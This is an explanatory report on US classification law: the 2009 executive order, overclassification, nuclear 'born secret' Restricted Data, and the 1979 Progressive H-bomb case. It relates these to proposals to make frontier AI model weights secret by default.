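# Born-secret classification, the costs of overclassification, and secrecy by default for AI model weights

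## What is classified information, and what are AI model weights?

Classified information is information that a government has formally restricted to people who hold a clearance and need to know it. In the United States, most of it becomes secret because an official decides that it should. The main exception is information about nuclear weapons, which the law has treated since 1946 as secret from the moment anyone creates it, or "born secret". Critics have long argued that the government classifies far too much information, a practice known as overclassification. An AI model's weights are the files of numbers that let a computer run the model. Some proposals would make the weights of the most capable models secret by default as well.

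### How officials classify information

Classification is the practice of designating information as officially secret. It is one of several ways governments protect information. *Managing Secrecy* (Relyea, 1998), a report for the research service of the US Congress, also lists encryption and document registries. American classification grew out of military regulations, with a prototype system in 1912. Franklin D. Roosevelt issued the first executive order on classification in 1940. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch and needs no vote in Congress, so each president can rewrite the classification rules, and many have done so.

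The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), signed by Barack Obama, sets the current classification rules. No later president has replaced it. In August 2026, the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives body that supervises the classification system, still cited it in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) as the source of the rules.

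The order sets four conditions for original classification, the first decision that a piece of information is secret. An official with the authority to classify must make the decision. The government must own or control the information, or have produced it or had it produced. The information must fall into one of eight categories, which include military plans, intelligence sources, foreign relations, and scientific matters relating to national security. Finally, the official must conclude that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to result in damage to the national security" and be able to identify or describe that damage. This last condition is weaker than it seems, because the reason marked on the document need only cite the category.

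The expected damage also determines the classification level. Information is Confidential if its release would cause "damage," Secret if it would cause "serious damage," and Top Secret if it would cause "exceptionally grave damage." The order contains no scale or worked example for distinguishing these grades of damage, so the choice of level depends largely on the judgment of the person deciding.

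That person must be the president, the vice president, an agency head, or an official who has received the authority in writing. According to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, a trade-press article of October 2026, an Air Force notice put the number of officials with original authority in the hundreds.

Most secret documents come from people who have no such authority. An analyst who summarizes a Secret report has to mark the summary Secret too, which is called derivative classification. Often the analyst works from a classification guide, which lists the secret elements of a subject and the level and duration of classification for each. The guide lets thousands of employees apply one official's judgment, including any mistakes in it. A document that draws on several sources takes the longest period of secrecy among them, so one source can keep the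 whole document secret after the others' periods have ended.

ISOO's last government-wide count, for 2017, was 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, an advocacy article of September 2026. That is more than 800 derivative decisions for each original one. The ratio is rough at best, since ISOO stopped publishing these totals because the agencies' figures were poor and inconsistent.

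A person may see classified information only if an agency has found them eligible (a clearance), they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they need the information for a particular government task (a "need to know"). Even a general with a Top Secret clearance has no right to browse Top Secret files on subjects outside their work.

Declassification, the official decision that information is no longer secret, is supposed to be planned from the start. Under the White House order, the official who first classifies information sets a date or event on which secrecy ends. If no earlier date is apparent, the usual term is 10 years, and the official may extend it to 25. Records of permanent historical value are automatically declassified at 25 years, even if nobody has reviewed them, but agencies can obtain exemptions that run to 50 years, to 75, and in some cases longer. The exemptions are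 numerous enough that ISOO issued a comprehensive list of them in August 2026. Members of the public may also ask an agency to review a specific document, and may appeal a refusal to a panel of senior officials from several departments.

### Three ways to classify too much

Officials overclassify when they classify information that needs no protection, set the classification level too high, or keep information secret for too long. The 2009 order addresses all three errors. Officials must leave information unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, choose the lower level if there is significant doubt about the level, and declassify information as soon as it no longer meets the standard for classification. The order also bars classifying information to hide lawbreaking or spare an agency embarrassment. The rules on doubt give no one a right to sue, so compliance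 depends on the agencies themselves.

Relyea recounts that in 1985 a Pentagon commission led by the retired general Richard Stilwell concluded that too much information appeared to be classified, and much of it at a higher level than was warranted. The commission found no verifiable figures on how much classified material the Defense Department and its contractors produced each year, so its conclusion was an informed impression rather than a measurement.

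The Public Interest Declassification Board, an advisory body that Congress created in 2000, gives a current example of secrecy that lasts too long in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026). The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 left behind a 7,000-word summary of what presidential intelligence briefings had contained about al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden and Afghanistan in the three years before the attacks, along with seventeen transcripts of interviews with the president, the vice president, other senior officials and experts. More than two decades later these records were still classified, against the commission's stated wishes. They had not yet reached their 25-year deadline for declassification, but records can be released before that deadline, and the board complains that the case for releasing these came much earlier.

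The distinction affects how much overclassification a reviewer finds. Suppose a document deserved to be Secret for five years but has been Top Secret for twenty. A reviewer who counts only needless classification would miss it, because it did need to be classified when it was written. It would be included if the reviewer counted all three errors.

### Secrecy by decision and secrecy by default

In the ordinary system, information is open until someone decides to classify it. Under secrecy by default, everything in a category is secret unless someone decides to release it, including documents that could not hurt anybody.

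An engineer at a government plant that makes missile parts might write a two-page note on how often the plant changes the oil in a vacuum pump. The pump is an ordinary commercial product, and its public manual recommends the same interval.

Under secrecy by decision, the note is unclassified because no official has ever ruled on pump oil and the plant's classification guide does not mention it. The engineer can send it to the manufacturer with a question about the filters. If she suspects that the note is sensitive, under the White House order she protects it for the time being and passes it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. To classify it, an official would have to describe the damage that disclosing the oil-change schedule could cause.

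Suppose instead that a law makes all information about the plant's production secret until the government releases it. The same two pages are secret as soon as the engineer writes them, and nobody has to judge them harmful first. She locks them in a safe, and the manufacturer's technician, who has no clearance, cannot read them. For the note to be released, someone must first think it worth requesting, and a reviewer must then find time to read it and be willing to take responsibility for releasing it. If no one asks and the law sets no end date, the note stays secret permanently.

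The two rules differ in what happens when an idle or overworked official does nothing. Information stays open under the first and secret under the second. This difference is also the best argument for secrecy by default. Suppose the engineer's note had contained one line that revealed a weakness in the missile, of a kind no guide had foreseen. Under secrecy by decision, the line would have gone to the manufacturer with the rest of the note, and the harm would have been done by the time an official noticed. Secrecy by default protects secrets that nobody anticipated, but it also withholds harmless details like the pump oil. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how common and how dangerous the unforeseen secrets in a category are, and on how quickly reviewers can release the harmless material.

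Actual systems mix the two. A broad classification guide works rather like a default for the employees who follow it, since they mark whatever it lists without reassessing the damage. Presidents have also shifted the balance. Critics of Ronald Reagan's 1982 order, Relyea reports, objected that it required officials to classify whatever fell within its categories and told them to lean toward secrecy when unsure, the opposite of the present rule. Even so, every guide rests on a decision by an official who can be asked to defend it. Nuclear weapons information, which the Atomic Energy Act calls Restricted Data, requires no such individual decision, and the 2009 order leaves that category to the Act.

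### What model weights are

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is a neural network, essentially a very long series of multiplications and additions that turns text into a prediction of what comes next. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random, so the output is gibberish at first. During training, a computer compares the model's predictions with real text, adjusts each weight slightly to improve the prediction, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, write software or refuse certain requests. The final values of the weights contain what the model has learned.

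A model's weights are stored in one or more ordinary computer files. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A trillion weights would take up about two terabytes. Running the model also requires a description of how the weights fit together, software, and suitable chips. The software is small compared with the weights, and free versions exist for many designs. Someone who copies the files and has the hardware can therefore run the model without paying to train it, which costs very large sums for the leading models.

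Stolen weights are much closer to a finished product than most secrets on paper. A thief who steals a missile blueprint still needs a factory, materials and skilled workers. Copying weights also leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block dangerous requests and close accounts, but it cannot do any of this with a stolen copy. Whoever holds the copy can also train the model further to remove much of its tendency to refuse requests.

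The usefulness of stolen weights has limits. The largest models need many expensive chips to serve more than a few users. The file does not contain the training data or methods in readable form, so it gives only partial help in building a successor, and its value falls as better models appear. A security officer can read a report and mark which paragraphs are secret, as the rules for classified documents require, but nobody can yet go through the billions of numbers in a model's weights and reliably mark the ones that hold dangerous knowledge.

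Private companies hold the weights of the leading models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep theirs on servers that they or their cloud providers run, and sell access to the models without releasing the weights. Other developers, including DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies, release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. The US government is also a customer. ExecutiveGov reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to deploy AI on its classified networks. Using a model on a classified network does not by itself make its weights classified.

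### Guarding a file, making it secret, forbidding its publication

People debating AI weights often conflate protecting them from theft, classifying them, and banning their release. These are separate measures that require different people to do different things.

Weight security means protecting a model's weights from theft by technical and physical means. A company can encrypt the file, reduce the number of employees who can access it, limit how much data can leave the network, and post guards at the building. It can do all this without an official's permission or a law declaring the weights secret, and it remains free to publish the weights at any time.

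Classification is a legal status that imposes duties on people who handle the information. If a company's weights became classified, engineers without a clearance would have to stop working with them, even if they had trained the model, and the company could no longer decide on its own whom to show them to. Classification does not by itself prevent theft. Under the White House order, a leak does not automatically declassify information, so a file can be on computers around the world and still be classified. The order covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it, which makes it an awkward fit for weights that a company trains at its own expense for its own customers.

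A publication ban forbids only publishing. Lawyers call it a prior restraint when a government imposes it in advance instead of punishing the publisher afterwards. Such a ban could cover weights that are not classified. A company's staff could still work with the weights, and customers could still use the model through the company's servers, but offering the weights for download would be illegal. The ban would end lawful open-weight releases of the models it covered, but it would do little against a foreign spy, who has no wish to publish. Classification under the 2009 order is not a general publication ban, because the order's sanctions, such as suspension or loss of access, apply to government employees, contractors, licensees and grantees, not to an outsider who works out the same information independently.

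The federal government currently relies mainly on the companies' own precautions. Donald Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI sets up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to their most advanced models. According to RTTNews' *Trump Signs Order To Promote Advanced AI Innovation And Security* (2026), the order also bars any reading that would authorize a mandatory license or permit for publishing or releasing an AI model.

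## What does it mean for nuclear information to be secret from creation?

American physicists began keeping nuclear research secret before their government asked them to. After chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, refugees such as Leo Szilard feared that Nazi Germany would use the discovery to build a bomb. Quist recounts in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a chapter of a treatise on security classification, that they took the problem to a government committee. In April 1940 an admiral there suggested that they themselves impose whatever censorship they thought necessary. By June a committee of scientists was reviewing papers on nuclear fission before publication. It sent the sensitive ones to only a few researchers and planned to print them later under their original dates so that the authors would keep the credit.

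The army took over the work in 1942 as the Manhattan Project and gave each person only the information needed for their own task. Formally, information was still classified only if someone had officially designated it, according to the project's security manual of November 1945, which had a grade even for "relatively unimportant administrative matters". In practice, everything about the project was secret, including its existence. Richard Hewlett, chief historian of the Department of Energy, traced the idea of "born-classified" information to this experience in a study printed with the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

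### How a wartime practice became law

After the war, Congress had to decide how much of this secrecy to keep. Senator Brien McMahon's first bill, in December 1945, would have let scientists share basic results freely and allowed a new civilian Atomic Energy Commission to restrict only "related technical information", meaning the techniques for achieving those results.

McMahon's committee gave up this distinction within four months. Quist attributes the change partly to the difficulty of drawing the line. News early in 1946 of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada had also shifted the political mood. The secretary of war, Robert Patterson, warned the senators that the Espionage Act of 1917 did not prohibit people from passing on militarily valuable information that private persons had discovered or developed.

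The committee retitled the relevant section of the bill from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information" and created the category of Restricted Data. Its members did not expect the secrets to last. They conceded in their report that other nations "can and will discover" the same science, and that the protection secrecy gave "grows weaker day by day". Many in the House of Representatives still thought the bill too lax, and a motion to send it back to committee failed by only nine votes. The bill became law on August 1, 1946.

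Congress replaced the law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, mainly because companies wanted to build power reactors and needed secret data to do it. The new Act let them see the data if they accepted the Commission's security rules. It barely changed the definition of Restricted Data, which is still in force.

### What the definition covers

The definition begins with "all data concerning" three subjects. It does not require the data to be harmful or specify who must have produced them or where.

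One subject is the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons". The 1946 text had omitted "design". "Utilization" extends the category beyond engineering to military matters, such as where the weapons are deployed.

The definition also covers information about "the production of special nuclear material", which essentially means plutonium and enriched uranium. If a company invents a cheaper way to enrich uranium for power stations, its work therefore falls under the definition, even if it has no interest in bombs.

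The Act also covers "the use of special nuclear material in the production of energy", which includes ordinary civilian power stations. Mary Cheh, a law professor at George Washington University, argued in a 1980 article that this language would cover evidence that reactors are unsafe, as well as a study showing that workers in nuclear plants run a higher risk of cancer. The House Committee on Government Operations reprinted her article with its report.

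The definition makes an exception for data that the government has declassified or removed from the category under section 142 of the Act. Because the three subjects are so broad, nuclear science stays open mostly because of this exception. Under a literal reading of the Act, a fact about a civilian reactor is public only because an official has released it, alone or as part of a whole field.

### How information enters and leaves the category

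Suppose a physicist with no clearance or government contract works out an improved enrichment process from library books. On the government's reading of the Act, her notes are Restricted Data as soon as she writes them, even though no official knows they exist. The Act prohibits her from communicating the idea to anyone without authorization, though not from having it. Quist points out that she might not even be allowed to possess her own work, since she has no clearance.

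Under the Atomic Energy Act, the government can recognize that information is already Restricted Data or remove it from that category, but strictly speaking it has no power to put information there. The Act does not call Restricted Data "classified", but lawyers infer that it is because the Act lets officials declassify it.

In practice, this meant the Commission had to review nearly all of the hundreds of thousands of wartime documents it inherited from the army in January 1947 before it could release them. Hewlett found that more than a year passed before any substantial amount of information came out. In August 1948 the Commission opened whole fields at once, including mathematics, instruments, and most of the physical and biological sciences, but it withheld anything involving fission, weapons or the heaviest elements.

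The legal test for release became easier to pass in 1954. Under the 1946 law, the Commission could release data only if it could be published without "adversely affecting the common defense and security". Almost any harm would fail that test. Under the 1954 Act, officials can release data if publication would not create "undue risk", so they can accept a small risk for the sake of science or industry. They must also review the category continuously. The Department of Energy, which inherited these powers in 1977, now applies the test.

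Some information leaves the category without becoming public. The Energy and Defense departments may jointly remove information that relates mainly to the military use of nuclear weapons if the military can adequately protect it as an ordinary defense secret. They call this information Formerly Restricted Data, a misleading name because it is still classified. Soldiers can then handle it with their normal military clearances. Foreign governments can receive it only under a formal agreement for cooperation.

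Before Formerly Restricted Data can become public, the two departments must make another joint decision, using a slightly different test of "unreasonable risk". If they disagree, the president decides. The Energy Department and the director of national intelligence can similarly move information about other countries' nuclear programs into a category that intelligence agencies find easier to use.

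### Prosecution and injunctions

Information can be Restricted Data regardless of what its holder knows or intends, but a criminal conviction depends on state of mind. The most serious disclosure offense under the Act is communicating Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage for a foreign nation. A lesser offense requires only "reason to believe" that the data will be used to do either. A person who shares Restricted Data with no reason to expect either result commits neither offense.

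Cheh thought the "reason to believe" standard far too easy to satisfy. A magazine editor who prints an article on reactor design probably has reason to believe that some foreign government will benefit, if only by confirming what it already knew. She also thought the Act's clearance rules applied regardless of intent, but argued that Congress had not extended them to privately developed information. On her reading, only the espionage provisions could apply to the physicist with the library books.

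Section 232 of the Act allows the government to ask a federal court for an injunction, an order forbidding someone to violate the law, before any violation has occurred. Since communicating Restricted Data with the necessary state of mind is a violation, the government can use the section to try to block an article before it is published. Cheh found strong evidence that Congress meant "communicate" to include publishing, but no sign that Congress realized it might be authorizing prior restraint. The government has only once sued a private party who refused to comply, when it obtained a temporary order against *The Progressive* magazine in 1979.

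### Did Congress mean to cover private work?

Hewlett found that the Commission relied on the born-classified idea throughout its existence, from 1946 to 1975, but almost never used the term. He had little doubt that Congress wanted tight control over what the government's own laboratories produced. It was much less clear whether Congress also meant to bind people who had never worked for the government, and officials argued about this for two decades.

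In July 1947, Attorney General Tom Clark considered whether the law covered private work. He saw "considerable indication" that Congress had intended to cover all atomic development, whoever sponsored it. But he admitted that applying the law to private work was difficult, and suggested that Congress could remove the doubt by adding a phrase such as "whatever the source of origin". The Commission forwarded his letter to the congressional committee responsible for atomic energy. Congress did not add the phrase then or when it rewrote the law in 1954.

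For the rest of the 1950s the Commission avoided the problem. Companies that wanted nuclear secrets signed a contract or got an access permit and accepted the Commission's rules in return, so the government's power over them came from their consent.

That arrangement came under strain in 1960, when several American companies proposed to work on the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium. Private firms in Western Europe had done much of the recent research, so excluding American companies would have put them at a disadvantage in an export market that the US government wanted to win. But centrifuges could also help more countries build bombs if they made enrichment cheap in small, easily hidden plants.

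The Commission's staff at first noted that a company that did not want the government's data would fall outside the permit rules. Five months later they reversed themselves, and the amended rules of April 1961 applied "irrespective of whether access to the Commission's Restricted Data information is desired". This was the first time the Commission had claimed control over companies that had not asked it for anything, though it avoided stating the principle outright. According to Quist, the Commission later asked four companies to stop their centrifuge research, and they did.

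By 1964 the staff had drafted a regulation, the proposed Part 26, that did state the principle. Anyone who wanted to share privately developed Restricted Data would need a permit. The draft justified this by reading the definition of Restricted Data to cover information from anyone, including people who had never taken part in the government's atomic work.

Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, was not persuaded. He thought controlling private ideas was such a drastic step that Congress would have announced it openly. He found that the Act's instruction to control Restricted Data was a statement of policy and granted no power. The clearance rules referred to contractors and licensees, which implied that the Commission had no authority over anyone else. The power to issue security regulations covered data that people received through activities the Act authorized. Barrett conceded that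 the definition, if read with only the main criminal sections, could include private data.

Franklin Parks, the Commission's lawyer, replied that the Act had to be read as a whole and in the context of 1946, when the public wanted the secret of the bomb closely guarded. Hewlett judged that Parks did not strictly refute Barrett's points but put them in a context that made the Commission's case look better. The Justice Department eventually accepted the regulation on condition that the Commission remove the specific references to criminal penalties.

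Public comments in 1967 raised the objections again. The New York City Bar Association observed that every other defense secret is "born free" until an official classifies it, while nuclear information is "born secret". It called the statutory basis for controlling private work "fragile support" for so large a restriction, and considered the proposal an unconstitutional limit on speech. The Commission's lawyers tried to answer the criticism by defining the covered information more precisely, but staff members then complained that precise definitions left loopholes. In January 1969 the commissioners, still unconvinced, sent the legal questions out for another opinion, and Part 26 went no further.

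The problem arose again later in 1969, when KMS Industries, a Michigan company, told the Commission that it was studying the use of lasers to produce nuclear fusion, research with possible weapons applications. The Commission had no regulation to apply, so it went back to negotiating contracts that involved no payment but would bind the company to secrecy. A patent application that the KMS physicist Keith Brueckner filed in 1970 nevertheless remained Restricted Data for four years.

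The rule most often reached private inventors through patents. In 1980 the Energy Department was sponsoring secrecy orders on 76 privately owned patent applications. The officials who ran the program could recall only one order in fourteen years on a private invention that contained no Restricted Data. The separate Invention Secrecy Act let inventors claim compensation for damage caused by a secrecy order, but the Atomic Energy Act had no equivalent provision for an invention that lost its value because it was Restricted Data.

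The best evidence that Congress intended to cover private work is Patterson's testimony. Senators heard that existing law did not cover what private persons discovered, and then wrote a definition covering "all data". The evidence against this reading is that many security provisions assume a contract, a license or a permit, and that Congress did not act on Clark's suggestion. Cheh argued that such an ambiguous law should not be read to cover private work, because the Supreme Court had refused in 1959 to read an unclear law as authorizing something constitutionally doubtful.

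Hewlett's history does not resolve the dispute, because he worked largely from the Commission's minutes and memoranda, which are better evidence of what officials believed their powers were than of what legislators meant. The House Committee on Government Operations printed his study but postponed its findings on Restricted Data because documents from the *Progressive* case had not arrived in time. Paul McCloskey, a member of the committee, complained that the government was using the threat of prosecution to intimidate scientists while conceding that a prosecution would probably fail.

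### What the current regulation adds

The Energy Department published no general regulation on classifying and declassifying Restricted Data until 1997, half a century after the first Act. The department rewrote that regulation, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*, in 2018. Officials usually call it 10 CFR Part 1045, after its place in the Code of Federal Regulations. As it stood in July 2026, the regulation softened the statutory rule considerably.

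Under Part 1045, new information that fits the definition is presumed to be Restricted Data until the department's director of classification reviews it. To keep it secret, the director must find that its release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk. The director considers whether knowledgeable people already know it, and whether it would help another country or a terrorist group obtain a weapon. The director also weighs the benefits of publication for public debate, education and economic growth. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the director must not classify the information.

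Like the 2009 order, the regulation bars secrecy meant to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. Officials also may not use the category to restrain competition, or to withhold information that concerns only the environment or the health and safety of workers and the public. This last prohibition would protect Cheh's hypothetical cancer study if the study revealed nothing else.

Reviewers start from lists of presumptions. Basic science, most civilian reactor technology, and the dates and places of American nuclear tests are presumed open. Detailed weapon designs, weapon vulnerabilities, and the special features of naval reactors are presumed secret. Either presumption can be overcome.

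Under the regulation, only the secretary of energy or the deputy secretary can classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, and they must do so personally and in writing. The department must then announce the decision in the *Federal Register*, but it need not give details. Quist dates the first use of this power to June 2001, when the secretary classified information about SILEX, a privately developed process for separating isotopes with lasers.

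These procedures are hard to reconcile with the Act. If information is secret by operation of law, nobody needs to classify it, and it is unclear what the secretary's signature adds. Quist, writing about an earlier version of the regulation, doubted that the Act gives officials the discretion to exclude information from the category, or to release it, merely because they doubt that it needs protection. As the government reads the text of the Act, the notes of the physicist with the library books are already secret, even though the regulation allows only two people in the country to make them so and neither knows about her.

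The limits on officials are also easier to remove than the secrecy. In May 2026 the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) set an expiry date for a long list of regulations, including Part 1045, which would have lapsed after five years unless the secretary extended it. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), the department withdrew the rule on July 9 after receiving objections but left in place a companion proposal with the same aim. If Part 1045 expired, the Act would still make nuclear information secret, but the published restraints on officials would be gone.

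### How the rule differs from ordinary classification

The ordinary system under the White House's 2009 order differs from the nuclear rule in four main respects.

| | Executive-order classification | Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An authorized official decides that the information is secret | The information falls within the definition in the Act |
| Burden of proof | The official must be able to identify or describe the damage from disclosure | Under the Act, release requires a finding that there is no undue risk; under Part 1045, an official must also justify keeping new information secret |
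| Duration | Usually 10 years, with automatic declassification of historical records at 25 years unless an exemption applies | No end date; secret until an official declassifies it |
| Reach over private persons | Information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it | Information from any source, on the government's reading; under Part 1045, private information requires a written decision by the secretary or deputy secretary |

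The two systems are now closer on the burden of proof than the phrase "born secret" suggests. In both, an official reviewing new information is supposed to have a reason for keeping it secret and to favor openness when in serious doubt. They differ most on information that no official has examined, which the Act keeps secret in the meantime.

The difference in how long information stays secret is much larger. Part 1045 bars automatic declassification of any document containing Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted Data. So if one paragraph of a diplomatic file discusses where nuclear weapons were stationed, the file doesn't open after 25 years as it otherwise would. It stays closed until a qualified reviewer deals with that paragraph. However, the department must check its classification guides at least every five years, and members of the public can propose information for release.

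Restricted Data stays classified after a leak, as ordinary classified information does. People with access to it may not confirm whether something in a newspaper is accurate. The Department of Energy will consider declassifying what has leaked if the disclosure is authoritative or credible enough.

Nuclear information can stay secret by default for decades. Between 1944 and 1946, the government filed 25 of the Manhattan Project's patent applications at the Patent Office but kept the papers in its own custody, in sealed packages. When the Energy Department reviewed its copies in 1979, it concluded that all 25 inventions were still Restricted Data. That June, the commissioner of patents opened the packages and received the applications. The 1954 Act forbids patents on inventions useful only in atomic weapons, so the department then formally abandoned the applications, but the information stayed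 secret.

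## Can the government forbid private citizens to publish what they worked out themselves?

A federal trial judge ruled in 1979 that the government can, at least when the subject is the hydrogen bomb. Newspapers made his order pointless before any higher court could review it. The case, *United States v. Progressive*, is still the main test of whether the First Amendment allows the government to enforce the born-secret rule against a private author.

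### The law of prior restraint

American courts are more suspicious of an order that forbids publication than of a penalty imposed afterwards. In the eighteenth century, the English jurist William Blackstone defined liberty of the press as freedom from "previous restraints", meaning that an author could print anything but might be punished for it later.

The Supreme Court applied this idea in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), when it struck down an injunction against a newspaper accused of defamation. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that there were exceptions, and that in wartime a government might stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships or the number and location of soldiers. Since *Near* did not involve military information, this was a remark in passing, and later courts have had to guess how far it extends.

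The Court returned to the question in 1971, when the government tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of decisions about the Vietnam War. The Court refused to block publication, ruling in a brief unsigned opinion that the government had not met its heavy burden of justification. The justices gave their reasons separately, and the House Committee on Government Operations reviewed them in its 1980 report. William Brennan would have required proof that publication would "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause a disaster comparable to endangering a troopship or starting a nuclear war. Potter Stewart asked for direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation or its people. Byron White stressed that Congress had passed no law authorizing such an injunction, and left open how he would rule if it passed one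 that was "express and appropriately limited".

The Atomic Energy Act did authorize injunctions, but one of the main disputes in the *Progressive* case was whether it was the kind of law White had in mind.

### How the article reached the government

Howard Morland had taken only a few science courses in college. He had been an Air Force captain, a commercial pilot and a carpenter before *The Progressive*, a left-leaning monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, asked him in 1978 to write about government secrecy. *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981) reports that he spent six months on the research. He read widely, toured weapons plants and museums, and interviewed Department of Energy officials. The magazine's managing editor, Samuel Day, believed that secrecy about the bomb did little to stop foreign governments and mainly kept Americans out of the debate.

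In February 1979 Day sent a draft of Morland's article to DeVolpi and his three co-authors, who worked at Argonne National Laboratory and had no access to secrets about hydrogen bombs. They found serious technical errors and no quantitative information. A few ideas were new to them, but they thought any qualified research group would arrive at the same ones, and that a country starting from the article would still need a multibillion-dollar program. They also thought Morland could make his case against secrecy with far less detail. One of them, George Stanford, worried that the article might prompt someone to begin research that would otherwise not have happened. Because the four later supported the magazine in court, their misgivings about the article are more credible than their reassurances.

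Another draft reached George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He urged the editors not to print it, and when they refused he gave it to the Department of Energy. On February 27 the editors sent the department a copy and asked it to check the article's accuracy. Officials replied that parts of the article were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine said it would publish unless a court stopped it. The government sued on March 8, and the next day Robert Warren, a federal judge in Milwaukee, temporarily barred publication.

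### Can public facts add up to a secret?

The government did not claim that Morland had stolen documents or seen classified ones, and it conceded that some of his facts were public. According to Warren's (1979) summary in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, it argued that public information could still become dangerous "when drawn together, synthesized and collated", and that the government could then classify the result. It also insisted that the article contained a core of information nobody had published. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the first atomic bombs, swore that the public literature did not reveal the design ideas in the manuscript.

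The argument about combining facts has some force, because showing which of several published ideas is correct can reveal something that was not public. Suppose a public map shows twenty paths through a minefield but not which one is safe. Someone who marks the safe path tells readers something new, even though that path was already on the map. Warren found that the open literature similarly suggested several possible designs but nowhere identified the right one.

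The government supported the argument with rulings under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request official records. In a 1978 ruling, a court held that names deleted from files on the assassination of Martin Luther King were not public just because an expert could work them out. But the court was deciding whether the government had to hand over its own papers, so the ruling does not show that the government could have forbidden the expert to print the names.

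The magazine cited its own precedent, the government's prosecution of a man named Heine during the Second World War. Heine had sent Germany reports on the American aircraft industry, which he compiled from magazines, catalogs and conversations at the New York World's Fair. An appeals court overturned his espionage conviction in 1945 because his sources had been open to anyone willing to take the trouble. The magazine's lawyers argued that if the government could not punish Heine for helping an enemy with public facts, it could hardly stop Morland from informing Americans.

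The magazine also argued that the Atomic Energy Act does not mention publishing, and that it defines Restricted Data so broadly that an author cannot easily tell which of his own conclusions are illegal to print. It said the definition was too broad and too vague to be constitutional.

### Judge Warren's decision

Warren had to decide from sworn written statements. He considered appointing his own panel of experts but concluded that it would only add more conflicting opinions. At the hearing on March 26 he offered the parties mediation by two weapons scientists, two representatives of the media and a lawyer or retired judge. The editors would not negotiate over their First Amendment rights. The New Zealand newspaper Press reported in *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979) that Warren was disappointed, because he had hoped to avoid setting "a dangerous precedent". He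 granted a preliminary injunction forbidding publication of the disputed passages until a trial.

Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since a country also needed a large industry and skilled scientists to build a hydrogen bomb. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that don't work and get the bomb sooner. He answered the claim that the information was easy to find by pointing out that only five countries had hydrogen bombs about twenty-six years after the first American test.

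He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that mistake, whereas wrongly allowing it might open the way to a nuclear war, which nobody could correct. Because of this "disparity of risk", he likened the article to a report of troop movements in wartime, and so brought it within the exception in *Near*.

He thought the Pentagon Papers were different because they were historical, their release threatened little more than embarrassment, and no specific statute had applied to them. He read the Act's word "communicates" to include printing in a magazine. He saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

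The weakest step in this reasoning is the claim that the harm was immediate. An enemy can sink a troopship in the same week that a newspaper prints its sailing date. Warren found that Morland's article would do "direct, immediate and irreparable damage", but the damage he described depended on some unnamed country reading it, deciding to build a hydrogen bomb, and completing a huge industrial project. Brennan had ruled out restraints based on conjecture about consequences. The comparison of risks also leaves out how likely the article was to contribute to a war, and without an estimate of that, the same reasoning could justify suppressing many physics textbooks.

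The government nevertheless had a serious case. *Near* treats punishment after publication as the proper remedy, but punishing an author does nothing about a weapon design that foreign governments have already read. Requiring immediate harm makes sense for disclosures about ships and troops, but the harm from knowing how to build a weapon develops over years, so a judge who waits until the danger is imminent will act too late. Officials also wanted to remove only the technical passages, which left Morland free to criticize secrecy in other ways.

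The magazine's best reply was that the technical passages were its evidence. Morland argued that a determined amateur could uncover the secret of the hydrogen bomb, and he could not prove it without showing what he had found. If he could do this in six months, a foreign government with trained physicists would gain little from reading his article. The editors also had reason to distrust the officials who decided which passages were dangerous, because those officials worked for the department whose secrecy the article criticized.

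The two sides disagreed most about how much time the article would save a foreign weapons program, and an injunction hearing based on affidavits was a poor way to settle that question. Warren said that "wise, intelligent, patriotic individuals" had reached opposite conclusions about the case.

### How the case ended

The magazine appealed and asked the Supreme Court to order a faster hearing. In July the Court refused because the magazine had caused delays of its own. Two justices dissented.

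Meanwhile Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, had concluded that the department let eminent government scientists publish ideas that it was now forbidding Morland to print. In August he set out his views in an eighteen-page letter to members of Congress and several newspapers. The House Committee on Government Operations reported that the letter disclosed substantially the same Restricted Data as Morland's article. On September 15 the government obtained a second restraining order, against the *Daily Californian*, a student-oriented newspaper in Berkeley that was about to print the letter. The government had not known that the *Madison Press Connection*, a Wisconsin newspaper, had also received the letter, and that paper published it in full the next day.

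The Justice Department dropped its case on September 17. The dispute was then moot, meaning that a decision would have no practical effect, so on October 1 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) without ruling on the merits. *The Progressive* printed Morland's article in its November issue. DeVolpi and colleagues described the half-year delay as the longest prior restraint on publication in American history.

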